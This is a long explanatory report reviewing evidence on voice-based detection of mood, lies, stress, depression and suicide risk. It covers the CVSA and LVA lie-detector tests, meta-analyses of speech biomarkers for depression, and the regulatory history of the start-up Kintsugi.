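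Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions*, studied writing rather than speech, using 7,680 responses from 97 adolescents. A single model for the group explained between 11% and 38% of the variation in negative emotions, depending on the emotion. When the researchers calculated the same model's performance separately for each adolescent, the average fell to between 6% and 11%. Much of the original success had come from differences between adolescents, such as some being sadder than others in general. A figure calculated over a whole group can therefore overstate how well a model tracks one person's mood.

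Separate models for each adolescent explained about as much variation (6% to 10%), but their predictions were closer to the actual ratings. Some of that gain may come from learning each person's usual level. The words linked to feeling bad also differed between adolescents, with one using more words about family and another more words about work. Fisher and colleagues report that predictions correlated significantly with actual emotions for more than 90% of the adolescents when they used the best model for each one. Choosing each model by its results makes this figure higher than it would be on new data.

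Two studies of other phone data also favour personal models. In *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2024), individual models significantly predicted at least one measure of future mood for 79% of 143 people, against 59% for a group model. In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (2026), models fitted to one person had the smallest errors, but the variation they explained was unstable and sometimes negative, meaning that in those cases always guessing the average would have been better.

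Personal models also need data that most users of voice analysis cannot get. The adolescents answered about 79 questionnaires each, and a model of someone's voice would need many recordings with a mood rating for each. A patient might agree to supply these for a few weeks so that an app could monitor them with fewer questions. First-time callers and job applicants have not supplied such recordings, so the relevant results for them are the ones on new speakers.

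## Detecting lies and stress from the voice

Liars have a strong reason to disguise their voices, unlike students who rate their mood for a research app. Companies have nevertheless sold voice-based lie detectors to police forces since the 1970s. They reason that lying makes people nervous and that nervousness changes the voice in ways a machine can detect. Both claims are sometimes true, and liars do on average sound slightly different from people telling the truth, but the difference is much too small for judging a single statement. When researchers tested the commercial devices on people they knew were lying, the devices did about as well as guessing.

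### The microtremor theory

In 1971 an American company, Dektor, introduced the Psychological Stress Evaluator, which drew a chart from a tape recording of someone's answers. The best-known later device is the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), from a private company then called the National Institute for Truth Verification. *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA* (Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues, 2008) summarises the theory in the company's manual, which holds that the muscles controlling the vocal folds tremble all the time, too faintly to hear. This "microtremor" supposedly causes small, regular variations in the frequency of the voice, which disappear under stress because the tremor stops.

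The CVSA plots a very short stretch of speech, often just a "yes" or a "no", and a trained examiner judges the shape of the plot. Examiners take a roughly triangular shape as a sign that the speaker is relaxed, and a rectangular one, which they call "blocking", as a sign of stress and therefore possibly a lie. The manual does not define what the plot's vertical axis measures.

Muscles in the arms and legs do tremble in this way, at about 8 to 12 cycles per second, but it is doubtful that the muscles of the larynx do. In a 1981 experiment, reprinted in a 2002 journal issue on voice stress (the American Polygraph Association's *Special Edition*), Shipp and Izdebski placed wire electrodes in two of a volunteer's laryngeal muscles and also recorded his biceps. The biceps showed a clear rhythm at 9 cycles per second, but the laryngeal muscles, recorded while he held a vowel, showed no rhythm between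 1 and 20 cycles per second.

An earlier study by Inbar and Eden found tremors of 10 to 20 cycles per second during speech sounds, but it used electrodes on the skin of the neck, which can pick up signals from other muscles. Shipp and Izdebski's evidence is also limited. They analysed one second of sound from one speaker, and they could not analyse ordinary conversation because the muscle activity changed too quickly.

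Even if the larynx has no microtremor, a device could still work by picking up another effect of stress on the voice. Finding out whether the devices work therefore requires testing them on people.

### How different liars sound

DePaulo and colleagues' 2003 review, *Cues to Deception*, combined 116 studies of lying that had examined 158 possible signs. Of the 50 signs examined in at least six studies, only 14 were reliably linked with lying. The usual measure of such a link is d, the difference between the averages for lies and truths, divided by the standard deviation. The largest d was 0.55, for how direct and involved speakers seemed from their words and voice together. It was 0.26 for how tense the voice sounded and 0.21 for pitch.

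If pitch follows a bell curve with the same spread in lies and truths, and half of all statements are lies, the best possible rule is to call every statement pitched above the midpoint between the two averages a lie. With an effect size of 0.21, this rule is right 54% of the time. The same calculation gives 55% for vocal tension and 61% for the strongest cue.

People without any equipment do equally well. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, catching 47% of lies and accepting 61% of truths. They did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see.

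In their review *Paraverbal indicators of deception*, Sporer and Schwandt (2006) looked at nine speech behaviours and found that four were linked to lying: higher pitch, a longer delay before answering, more speech errors and shorter messages. When they gave larger studies more weight, only two of the nine behaviours were reliably linked to lying. Many of the effects also varied with the content of the lie, the speaker's motivation and whether the speaker had time to prepare. They thought the mental effort of making up a story best explained the pattern. If they are right, the delay before a lie comes from thinking hard, so someone struggling to remember the truth would also take longer to answer.

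The published effects are probably exaggerated. Luke's *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) used computer simulations to show how publication bias and small studies could produce the larger effects in this literature, even if the real ones were tiny or absent. Suppose lying really raises pitch by a d of 0.2, and a researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. Groups this small differ so much by chance that a result is statistically significant only if the observed d is at least 0.64. If journals publish only the significant results, the published effect will be at least three times the real one.

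### Lying without stress, and stress without lying

Even a reliable sign of stress would be a poor sign of lying. The Paul Ekman Group, a company that teaches people to spot liars, warns in *how the voice can betray lies* that raised pitch alone is not a sign of deceit, because innocent people also become frightened, angry or excited.

Hollien and colleagues at the University of Florida showed that stress and lying can occur separately by recording volunteers' voices during each one alone. In one condition, volunteers calmly read false statements, such as an address where they did not live. In another, they read true statements while expecting electric shocks at the highest level they had said they could tolerate. Stress, measured by skin conductance, pulse and the volunteers' own ratings, was much higher in the second condition.

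Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of guilty suspects and 60% of innocent ones are stressed in a police interview. A machine that detected stress perfectly would flag 80% of the liars and 60% of the innocent. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) as a lie detector would be only 0.2, and measuring stress better could not raise it.

### Tests on known liars

The maker of the CVSA routinely claimed accuracy of 97% to 100% without giving evidence from controlled studies. In *Effectiveness of Detection of Deception Examinations using the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer*, Janniro and Cestaro (1996) tested the device at the US Defense Department's polygraph school. They randomly assigned 109 people to two groups. In one group, 55 people took a $100 bill from a metal box, hid it on themselves and denied taking it in an interview. The other 54 people knew nothing about the theft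 and told the truth. Four police officers certified by the manufacturer questioned everyone without knowing who was in which group.

The officers classified 53 of the 109 correctly, or 48.6%. They identified 32 of the 55 liars but only 21 of the 54 truth-tellers. Three other certified examiners who saw only the charts were right 49.8% of the time. Given the size of the study, the officers' true accuracy could plausibly be between 39% and 58%, so they may have a slight ability to detect lies, but an accuracy close to 97% is not plausible.

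The company responded that the device works only when the speaker is in "jeopardy", meaning that they have something to lose, but it had not defined how much. Janniro and Cestaro thought their mock theft had probably created enough jeopardy, but they accepted that it might not have.

Hollien and colleagues therefore induced stress and measured it. They chose volunteers with very strong opinions on subjects such as religion or gun control and had them say the opposite convincingly. The volunteers believed that friends or peers would watch, and in some recordings they were also threatened with electric shocks. The researchers kept the 48 speakers whose stress had risen enough, by 141% on average. From each recording they took one syllable of a neutrally worded sentence, so that the words could not reveal lying or stress.

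Two members of the Florida team, who held the manufacturer's certificate, judged the charts. So did three experienced operators sent by the manufacturer. The table shows how often each group saw "stress" or "deception" in a chart when it was present and when it was absent. For lies, the researchers compared high-stress lies with calm truths, which should be the easiest to tell apart.

| Team | What they looked for | Flagged when present | Flagged when absent |
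|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Stress | 57% | 62% |
| Manufacturer | Stress | 61% | 70% |
| Florida | Lies | 64% | 62% |
| Manufacturer | Lies | 65% | 70% |

Five phoneticians with almost no instruction in reading the charts did about as well as the manufacturer's experts. Both teams called most charts stressed or deceptive regardless of what the speaker was doing. The researchers also used recordings of military trainees who faced punishment if interrogators caught them lying, and whose hearts beat 140 to 170 times a minute during the lies. Across all the material, false alarms were at least as common as correct detections. If the researchers had reported only the correct detections, the device would have seemed to work moderately well.

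Some police forces use a different program, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), from the Israeli company Nemesysco. Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues (2009), in *Stress and Deception in Speech*, tested it with recordings of 24 men and 24 women, and it too performed at chance level. They also answered the argument that laboratory stress is too weak. If the recordings had contained too little stress for the program to detect, it should have flagged almost nobody, but it raised many false alarms. LVA might still respond to extreme fear, but the false alarms show that something other than stress was setting it off.

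### In jails and police interviews

Field tests involve realistic lies, but researchers must also find out who lied. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), an article from the US Justice Department's research agency, describes a study that used urine tests to check people's answers. Researchers interviewed 319 men within 24 hours of their arrival at the Oklahoma County jail and asked whether they had recently used any of five drugs. They ran the CVSA in one period and LVA in another. Officials from the two companies had approved the questions, and the companies' certified examiners interpreted the recordings alongside the research team.

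The devices caught 15% of the lies on average and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the truthful answers. The researchers put overall accuracy at about 50%. LVA looked somewhat better than the CVSA, catching 21% of the lies with 5% false alarms, while the CVSA caught 8% with 10% false alarms. But only about 45 of the men had lied, and they were split between the two devices, so LVA's advantage rests on very few people. The urine tests were also an imperfect standard, because a heavy marijuana user can test positive long after stopping and so seem to be lying when he is not.

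Only 14% of the men lied about their drug use, compared with 40% in an earlier survey by the same researchers in the same jail. Both groups knew that they would have to give a urine sample, but only the later group had heard that a computer would detect their lies. People are more honest if they think someone can check their answers, which psychologists call the "bogus pipeline" effect.

The machine does not have to work for this to happen, and a fake one might have the same effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the earlier survey took 20 minutes instead of five and covered different arrestees. The National Institute of Justice also says the effect might fade as people learn that the devices are inaccurate.

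Horvath, McCloughan and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of Auditors' and Layered Voice Analysis LVA Operators' Judgments of Truth*, used recordings of police interviews with 74 suspects. Two trained LVA operators correctly judged 48% of the truth-tellers and 25% of the liars. Three interviewers who only listened to the recordings correctly judged 68% of the truth-tellers and 71% of the liars. The researchers suggest that earlier successes of LVA may have come from the operators' own judgement. An operator in a real investigation hears the suspect's story and sees the program's output, and can easily credit the program with a conclusion that came from the story.

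The science blogger Neuroskeptic points out in *More Bad News For Voice "Lie Detection"* that the researchers used a polygraph to decide who had lied. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating, and its accuracy is also disputed, so when LVA and the polygraph disagreed, either could have been wrong. There is better evidence on 18 suspects who claimed innocence and later confessed. The LVA operators identified 42% of them and the listeners 70%. The sample is small, and police may get confessions more easily from people who sound guilty, which would inflate the listeners' score. Even so, the listeners' advantage on the same recordings is hard to explain if the program added useful information.

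The next table puts the tests side by side, with J calculated from the published percentages. A J of 0 is guessing.

| Test | Liars caught | Truth-tellers cleared | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock theft, CVSA | 58% | 39% | −0.03 |
| High-stress lies, CVSA, manufacturer's team | 65% | 30% | −0.05 |
| Jail, CVSA | 8% | 90% | −0.02 |
| Jail, LVA | 21% | 95% | 0.16 |
| Police interviews, LVA | 25% | 48% | −0.27 |
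| Police interviews, listeners | 71% | 68% | 0.39 |
| Unaided people, Bond and DePaulo | 47% | 61% | 0.08 |

The listeners in the police study detected lies far better than people usually do. They were experienced interviewers, and the polygraph examiners whose judgments they were scored against may have responded to some of the same things in the suspects' stories.

### The makers' defence

In 2003, the US National Research Council reviewed lie detection. It criticized the polygraph but found little or no scientific basis for replacing it with voice stress devices. The devices' makers and supporters have given several replies, some stronger than others.

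One argument is that the devices work only when the speaker is really afraid. The early evidence for this came from Gordon Barland, who analysed the voices of 14 criminal suspects with the Psychological Stress Evaluator in 1973. He reached a decision on eight of them, and all eight decisions matched the polygraph results. One of the device's inventors, who knew nothing about the cases, judged 11 of the 14 deceptive. In Barland's low-stress experiment, volunteers lied about a number they had chosen, and the device did no better than chance.

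But the polygraph examiner had concluded that all 14 suspects were lying, so the sample included no one the polygraph had cleared. Someone who called every suspect a liar without listening would have agreed with the polygraph every time. Brenner and colleagues, in another study in the American Polygraph Association's collection, report that a larger field experiment Barland ran later found no ability to tell the two groups apart. Hollien's team also used the threat of electric shocks, and the CVSA still failed.

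In *Investigation and Evaluation of Voice Stress Analysis Technology*, Haddad, Ratley and colleagues (2002) evaluated two devices, the Vericator and the Diogenes Lantern, at a US Air Force laboratory and concluded that both recognise stress. The makers can cite that finding, but the report found no proof that the devices detect deception. It had too few recordings of deceptive stress to test whether they distinguish the stress of lying from other emotional stress or from physical strain.

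Other research gives the stress claim mixed support. Brenner and colleagues list studies in which scores on the Psychological Stress Evaluator fell after ten minutes of relaxation, or rose and fell with other bodily signs during a demanding mental task. In a study for NASA, however, scores from the voices of Skylab astronauts barely changed with their presumed workload. In another study in the collection, Lynch and Henry had 43 students read neutral and obscene words aloud. The students rated the obscene words as much more unpleasant, but neither trained nor untrained analysts could tell from the charts which words were obscene.

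Part of the trouble was that scorers read the same charts differently. In four studies, the correlation between scorers was 0.89, 0.55, 0.39 and 0.38. By Spearman's formula from an earlier section, a score with a reliability of 0.38 could not have a correlation with stress above about 0.62, even if the device were perfect. The positive studies make it plausible that some devices respond to some kinds of stress, but they do not help a police officer find out why a suspect is stressed.

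The makers also say that their critics are competitors. NITV Federal Services, as the CVSA's maker is now called, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the polygraph industry was behind a broad effort to discredit its product, according to Walker's *A Guilty Voice*. The claim has some basis, since a polygraph school ran the mock-theft study and the polygraph association's journal reprinted many of the early studies. But the manufacturer's supporters chose the mock-theft study's examiners, and one of the manufacturer's instructors monitored the sessions. The Florida phoneticians and the Oklahoma health department, which ran the jail study, were not in the polygraph business, and they got similar results.

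The company's website links to ten studies or summaries supporting the CVSA. Walker reports that most are decades old, do not directly test the device as a lie detector or have not had peer review. A co-author of what the company calls the first peer-reviewed study was then director of the company's association of CVSA examiners. NITV also asks why more than 3,000 law-enforcement agencies would depend on a device no better than chance. The jail study suggests one reason, which is that a device will seem useful to its operators if it makes suspects more honest or frightens them into confessing.

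### A withdrawn paper and British benefit claims

Nemesysco, which does not rely on the microtremor theory, says that LVA picks up emotional and cognitive reactions in the voice and allows "truth verification" in real time, over the phone or from a recording. In 2007 two Swedish phoneticians, Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda, published *Charlatanry in Forensic Speech Science*, which criticised both kinds of device. They used LVA's patent to work out how it operates. A digital recording is a series of numbers, and the program counts the places where one number sticks out from its neighbours or where the numbers stay nearly level. Eriksson and Lacerda argued that these counts depend largely on how the equipment digitised the sound, and that nobody had given a reason to think they reflect emotions or lies.

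After Nemesysco complained and threatened legal action, the publisher removed the article from the journal's website, though Neuroskeptic noted in 2013 that it was still available elsewhere online. The removal does not show that the analysis was wrong. But an argument from a patent is weaker evidence than a test on real speech, because the program on sale may differ from the patented method. Harnsberger's experiment and the police interviews are better grounds for doubting LVA, and neither depends on knowing how it works.

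From 2007 the British government's Department for Work and Pensions funded trials in which local councils used software based on LVA during phone calls with people claiming welfare benefits. Callers whom the software rated as low-risk could have their claims processed faster, while the others faced more checks. In 2010 the department decided against wider use because the trials had not shown that the technology worked consistently. Some councils remained interested. In 2013 Neuroskeptic mentioned a local politician who had recently resigned after leaking details of a council's plan to use LVA on callers.

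Savings in a trial like this would be hard to interpret. If callers know that software is analysing their voices, some may drop a false claim for the same reason that fewer arrestees lied in Oklahoma. Councils would also find more fraud among flagged callers because they checked them more thoroughly. To learn whether the software could identify dishonest callers, a council would have to check a random sample of the callers the software had cleared just as thoroughly.

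### Combining many cues

Machine learning programs can use more than one sign of stress. In early work on machine learning for deceptive speech, Graciarena and colleagues (2006) cite experiments in which pitch rose during lies, especially among highly motivated speakers. They also list cues that investigators use, including hesitation sounds, delayed answers and word choice. Several weak cues together can be more accurate than any one alone, provided that each adds new information and the pattern holds in the next group of speakers.

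The signs of lying often change from one set of cases to another. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* (2025) describes the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke's work on people who make public appeals about a missing relative, some of whom turn out to have killed that relative. In earlier research, her team separated honest from deceptive appeals with 90% accuracy by combining facial expressions with features of speech, such as using fewer words and more tentative ones like "maybe". The same signs failed when ten Brinke tried them on new cases.

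Levine, who studies deception, sees this as typical. He calls research on cues to deception a prime example of psychology's replication problem and blames statistical models that researchers fit too closely to their own data and rarely test on other researchers' data. In his view, the best-documented difference is that liars give fewer details, which concerns their words rather than their voice.

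Modern speech embeddings are even more prone to this problem because each contains far more numbers than a typical deception dataset has speakers. If the liars and truth-tellers in a dataset are different people, a network can learn to recognise the speakers instead of signs of lying, as the depression detector in the opening section apparently did with its patients.

It is also hard to label recordings reliably as lies or truth. Researchers know who is lying when they have told volunteers to lie, but those volunteers have little at stake. For lies told in court or to the police, researchers must rely on verdicts, confessions or physical evidence, each of which can be wrong or available only for unusual cases. A company that sells a new voice-based lie detector should therefore be able to show results from a test on unfamiliar speakers, topics and recording equipment, with the truth established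 independently. It should also compare its program with people who listen to the same recordings, since LVA looked worst in that comparison.

### Interrogations, complaints and hiring

Police still use the CVSA despite the poor results. American federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, but it exempts government agencies. According to Walker's article, which draws largely on the *Chronicle*'s investigation, the newspaper identified 26 Californian law-enforcement agencies that mentioned the CVSA in job advertisements or other material. Ten said they used it only to screen applicants, and seven said they had stopped using it or had never used it. The state prison system gave 4,706 CVSA tests to job applicants between 2021 and early 2023, when it stopped using the device for hiring.

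A false result can do the most harm in an interrogation. In 1998 police in Escondido, California, questioned Michael Crowe, aged 14, about the murder of his 12-year-old sister. They connected him to a CVSA and told him that he had failed the test and that the machine could detect feelings he was unaware of. Crowe later said he had begun to doubt his memory, and he eventually told the police he supposed he had done it. A judge declared him factually innocent in 2012. In litigation over the case, the manufacturer's executive director stated in a sworn declaration that "The CVSA is not capable of lie detection" and should serve only as an investigative aid.

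The device has also affected complaints against prison guards. In 2017 Raymond Whitall, a prisoner at Salinas Valley State Prison, alleged that guards had beaten him. An investigating lieutenant found that his injuries did not fit the guards' account. Whitall then agreed to a CVSA test. The examiner saw signs of deception in only one of his six answers, on whether he had struck staff with his cane, and wrote that this put his reliability in doubt. The prison closed the inquiry. Lawyers who reviewed other complaints at the prison that year found that officials had tested prisoners who reported abuse but not the accused officers. They also found that officials dismissed complaints when prisoners refused the test, and sometimes when they passed it.

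## Depression and other disorders: reported accuracy

Several psychiatric disorders have symptoms that involve speech, whereas lying has no fixed effect on the voice. Researchers were already analysing the speech of patients with mood disorders in 1938. In recent studies of depression, the best models typically identify correctly a little over 80% of people with the disorder and a little over 80% of those without it. A much larger study by the company Kintsugi reported 71% and 74%. Most of these figures measure agreement with a questionnaire, not with a doctor's diagnosis.

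### How a disorder could change speech

Depression can slow both movement and thought, which doctors call psychomotor retardation. Speaking requires finding words and coordinating the muscles of the chest, larynx and tongue, so slowing should produce longer pauses, fewer syllables per second and a flatter voice. This fits a comparison cited in *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (Marie, Machart and colleagues, 2025), in which depressed patients spoke more slowly than healthy people, had lower and less varied pitch, and had more jitter and shimmer.

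Mania has roughly the opposite effect. Patients often talk fast and at length and are hard to interrupt, which psychiatrists call pressured speech. Some people with schizophrenia show less emotion in their faces and voices and speak in a monotone even when they say they feel something.

These symptoms are common but not universal. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists nine symptoms of major depression and requires only five for a diagnosis. Slowing or agitation counts as one of the nine. Someone can be severely depressed and speak normally, so even a program that detected slowed speech perfectly would miss them.

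Some medicines also slow speech. Antipsychotic drugs can make movement stiff and slow, and most people diagnosed with schizophrenia take them. *Speech and Voice Quality as Digital Biomarkers in Depression*, by Briganti and Lechien, describes a study in which software distinguished 20 people with schizophrenia from 20 with depression with 93% accuracy. Such results are hard to interpret because the software may have detected the disorder, the treatment or both.

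### The reference standard

No blood test or scan can show who is depressed, so researchers compare their software with another assessment, called the reference standard. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*, a 2025 review by Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, lists the standards used in 105 studies. Fifty-one used the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8 or PHQ-9). On the PHQ-9, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, from 0 to 3, and researchers usually count a total of 10 or more as depression. Another 23 studies used the Beck Depression Inventory, which people also fill in themselves. Ten used the Hamilton scale, which a clinician scores after an interview, ten used DSM criteria, and eight did not report their standard.

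Questionnaires can miss depression when people hide their symptoms, and can wrongly indicate it when a physical illness causes poor sleep, tiredness and loss of appetite. The cut-off also puts people with scores of 9 and 10 in different classes, although they may hardly differ. Clinicians can also be wrong. Maran and colleagues note that in field trials of the DSM-5 criteria, clinicians showed little agreement about who had major depression.

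The reference standards also partly measure speech. The PHQ-9 includes an item on moving or speaking so slowly that other people could have noticed. The Hamilton scale has an item for slowness of thought and speech, and the Young Mania Rating Scale assigns up to 8 points for fast or excessive talking. Software may therefore match these scores partly by detecting what a listener has already heard. That is fine for monitoring a patient between appointments, but it is weak evidence that software can detect something in a voice that a clinician would miss.

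### Pooled results for depression

Maran and colleagues combined the results of the 105 studies in a meta-analysis. Many research teams had tried several models, so the reviewers recorded each study's highest and lowest reported values and pooled the two sets separately. A second review, *AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring* (2025), covered 96 studies of 20 diseases, and its pooled figures for psychiatric disorders come from 11 studies with 2,577 participants. The last column of the table is Youden's J, where 0 means no better than guessing.

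| Pooled result | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, highest values | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Depression, lowest values | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Psychiatric disorders, second review | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The figures in the first row are probably too high, because choosing a model by its test results inflates its score. The reviewers also took the highest sensitivity and the highest specificity separately, so the two may come from different models. A model that flags nearly everyone has high sensitivity and one that flags almost nobody has high specificity, even if neither is useful. The figures in the second row are biased downward.

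Results also differed greatly between studies. Each study's highest reported sensitivity fell between 0.25 and 1.00. Reviewers describe such variation with I², the share of the differences between results that chance in sampling people cannot explain, and usually regard 75% as high. Here it was between 94% and 99.9%. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how any particular product would perform.

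Of the 105 studies, 35 used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews in which 189 volunteers spoke to a virtual interviewer called Ellie. Its reference standard for depression is the PHQ-8 questionnaire. Maran and colleagues point out that the dataset has about five depressed women for every eight non-depressed women, but only two depressed men for every seven non-depressed men.

A model could therefore use the speaker's sex as a shortcut. DAIC-WOZ includes 87 women and 102 men, according to Briganti and Lechien, and a program that called every woman and no man depressed would have a sensitivity and a specificity of about 60% each. That is nearly the same as the pooled lowest values in the table, so a modest result on these recordings may have nothing to do with depression. Published accuracy also varies widely. Briganti and Lechien list 68% for one model and 96.5% for another, while calling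 nobody depressed would be right about 70% of the time.

Maran and colleagues judged 50 of the 105 studies to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. In 78, it was unclear whether the researchers knew who was depressed when they processed the voices. In 85, it was unclear how much time had passed between the recording and the assessment, which matters because depression can lift or worsen within weeks. The second review found a high risk of bias in most of its studies, especially in how researchers chose participants. Of its 96 studies, 50 had fewer than 100 people.

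Maran and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between the methods researchers used to validate their models. This offers limited reassurance, because they grouped studies by how the data were divided, not by whether the same speakers were in both the training and the test recordings.

### Suicide risk

The evidence on suicide risk is weaker. Marie and colleagues reviewed 33 studies published between 2000 and 2024, with a median of 67 participants. Thirteen of the studies came from one institution, Vanderbilt University. "At risk" could mean that a person had suicidal thoughts, had attempted suicide before, had a high score on a scale or had worried a clinician. A hospital would want to predict later suicide attempts, which none of these definitions captures.

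Marie and colleagues conclude that the voices of people at risk differ consistently from those of others, but the direction of the differences varies between studies. In one study, people at risk read a text aloud at a lower pitch than the comparison group, and the lowest resonance of their vocal tract was also lower. In a study of adolescents, pitch and lowest resonance were both higher in those at risk. Their pitch averaged 221 hertz against 151, a gap large enough that a different mix of boys and girls in the two groups might explain it.

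The comparison group matters as well. If researchers compare suicidal patients with healthy volunteers, a program can succeed by detecting depression or distress. A doctor in an emergency department usually knows that a patient is distressed but needs to know which distressed patients are in danger. One of the studies did compare people at risk with depressed patients and found longer stretches of voiced sound in those at risk, but its researchers reported no test of whether chance could explain the difference.

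### Phone calls from people with bipolar disorder

People with bipolar disorder have periods of depression and of mania, so researchers can compare the same patient's voice at different times. *Voice analysis as an objective state marker in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Busk and colleagues, 2016) did this with ordinary phone calls from 28 outpatients in Copenhagen. For 12 weeks, an app on the patients' phones computed 6,552 acoustic features from their calls. Every two weeks, a researcher who had not seen the phone data interviewed the patients and scored their depression on the Hamilton scale and their mania on the Young scale. The team assigned each score to the calls from the day of the interview and the three days before it.

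The main results were an AUC of 0.89 for manic or mixed states and 0.78 for depressive states. AUC is the area under a curve that plots a test's sensitivity against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen recording from, say, a manic period than to one from a stable period. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.89 allows a threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are both about 81%, and for 0.78 both are about 71%.

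The researchers used less balanced thresholds, as the table shows. They also trained a separate model for each patient with enough data.

| Model | State | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all patients | Manic or mixed | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| One model for all patients | Depressive | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| One model per patient (3 patients) | Manic or mixed | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
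| One model per patient (13 patients) | Depressive | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues call the shared model "user-independent", but they did not test it on new patients. They split the data at random, so calls from the same person, and even from the same few days, could be in both the training and test sets. Only 21 of the clinical ratings showed a manic or mixed state. If most of these came from a few patients, the model could have done well by recognising their voices or phones. A model for a single patient cannot benefit from this, and the individual models were much worse at detecting mania. But there were only three individual models, and they had less data to learn from, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that the shared model relied on recognising patients.

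An earlier study, which Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues cite, also found mania (AUC 0.81) easier to detect than depression (AUC 0.67). But it had only six patients, and their manic symptoms were mild.

The patients in Copenhagen also rated their own mood in the app every day. When the researchers combined the voice features with these ratings and the patients' other answers, the shared model's accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.66 for depression and from 0.72 to 0.75 for mania. They did not test the patients' answers alone, so the study can't show whether analysing someone's calls gives a clinic more information than asking one question a day.

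### Sound and words in clinical recordings

Most clinical studies don't analyze patients' words, and only 15 of the 105 studies in the meta-analysis did. In research on suicide risk, Marie and colleagues found that programs did better when they combined the sound of speech with the words and background information about the speaker. Words also predicted mood better than acoustic features did among the students, discussed in an earlier section, who described their feelings to an app.

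Some companies now analyse both the meaning and the sound of speech. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, studied one such model in a large American organisation that provides health insurance and care. The researchers, some of whom worked for Ellipsis Health, a company in this field, describe most earlier research as small pilot studies under highly controlled conditions. A product that uses words may well be more accurate, but its accuracy is not evidence for a vocal biomarker in the strict sense, because a transcript alone might give equally accurate results.

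### Kintsugi's claims and its published study

Kintsugi, a start-up in Berkeley, California, spent seven years and about $30 million on software to detect depression and anxiety from the voice. The company told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2025, in slides titled *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, that the software analysed 20 seconds of sound. It would run in the background of a medical call, in any language, and alert the clinician to signs of either condition.

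Kintsugi's peer-reviewed evidence is *Evaluation of an AI-based voice biomarker tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, *Annals of Family Medicine*, 2025). In the study, 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada recorded themselves talking freely on their own devices and filled in the PHQ-9. Kintsugi trained its model on 10,442 recordings and tested it on the other 4,456. The model identified 71.3% of the people who scored 10 or more and correctly classified 73.5% of the others as below that score, which gives a Youden's J of 0.45.

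For about 20% of the recordings, the software gave no definite result and recommended further evaluation. Mazur and colleagues list these cases separately from the false positives and false negatives, which suggests that the 71% and 74% apply only to people who received a definite result. In that case, if uncertain results were equally common among participants with and without depression, the software flagged about 57% of all depressed participants.

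The errors also differed between men and women. Women were 69% of the participants but 78% of the false positives. Men were 28% of the participants, 20% of the false positives and 32% of the false negatives. Adjusted for their share of participants, women were about 1.6 times as likely as men to be wrongly flagged as depressed. This could happen if depression was more common among the women than the men in the training data, because the model might then treat a female voice as a mild sign of depression.

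Briganti and Lechien rated the study at high risk of bias because Kintsugi recruited participants through social media and relied on a questionnaire they completed themselves. The company also fully controlled the data and the decision to publish, although two of the five authors declared no conflict of interest. The study's size is a strength, since chance alone could move a result from 4,456 recordings by only a few percentage points. But the study did not test the claims about anxiety or other languages, and people who choose to record themselves for a study may sound different from patients talking with a nurse.

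Grace Chang, the founder, also told the FDA's advisers that during one clinic's trial, the software had identified depression in a veteran at his first visit, when it would usually take five or six visits. A single case cannot show how often the software is wrong.

### Did the FDA turn Kintsugi down?

Kintsugi closed in February 2026, and accounts of why differ. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, wrote that it shut down after failing to secure FDA clearance, which could suggest that the FDA refused it. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics wrote in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that the company had spent $16 million on regulatory work and never got to file its application. Chang's closing letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, says that the company "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could take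 to mean that it obtained clearance.

De Novo is the FDA's route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent already on the market. Before applying, a company can ask for "pre-submission" meetings, in which the agency comments on its plans but makes no decision on the device.

Documents from the FDA's meeting on 6 November 2025 support Innolitics's account. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes Kintsugi's De Novo submission as "upcoming". The company's slides list four pre-submission meetings, one a year from 2022 to 2025, and the last was still about the design of further studies. Kintsugi closed about three months after the hearing, and its letter does not mention a refusal.

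The evidence as a whole indicates that Kintsugi ran out of money before it applied to the FDA, and that the FDA neither authorised nor rejected its software. The lack of a public record would not be enough to show this, because the FDA generally keeps pending and unsuccessful applications confidential.

The planned application would have relied on a stronger study than the published one. In *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the FDA's transcript, Chang says that clinicians interviewed each participant for one and a half to two hours using the SCID-5, a scripted interview for diagnosing psychiatric disorders. Neither the clinicians nor the software's operators were supposed to know the other's result. Chang did not give the study's results at the hearing.

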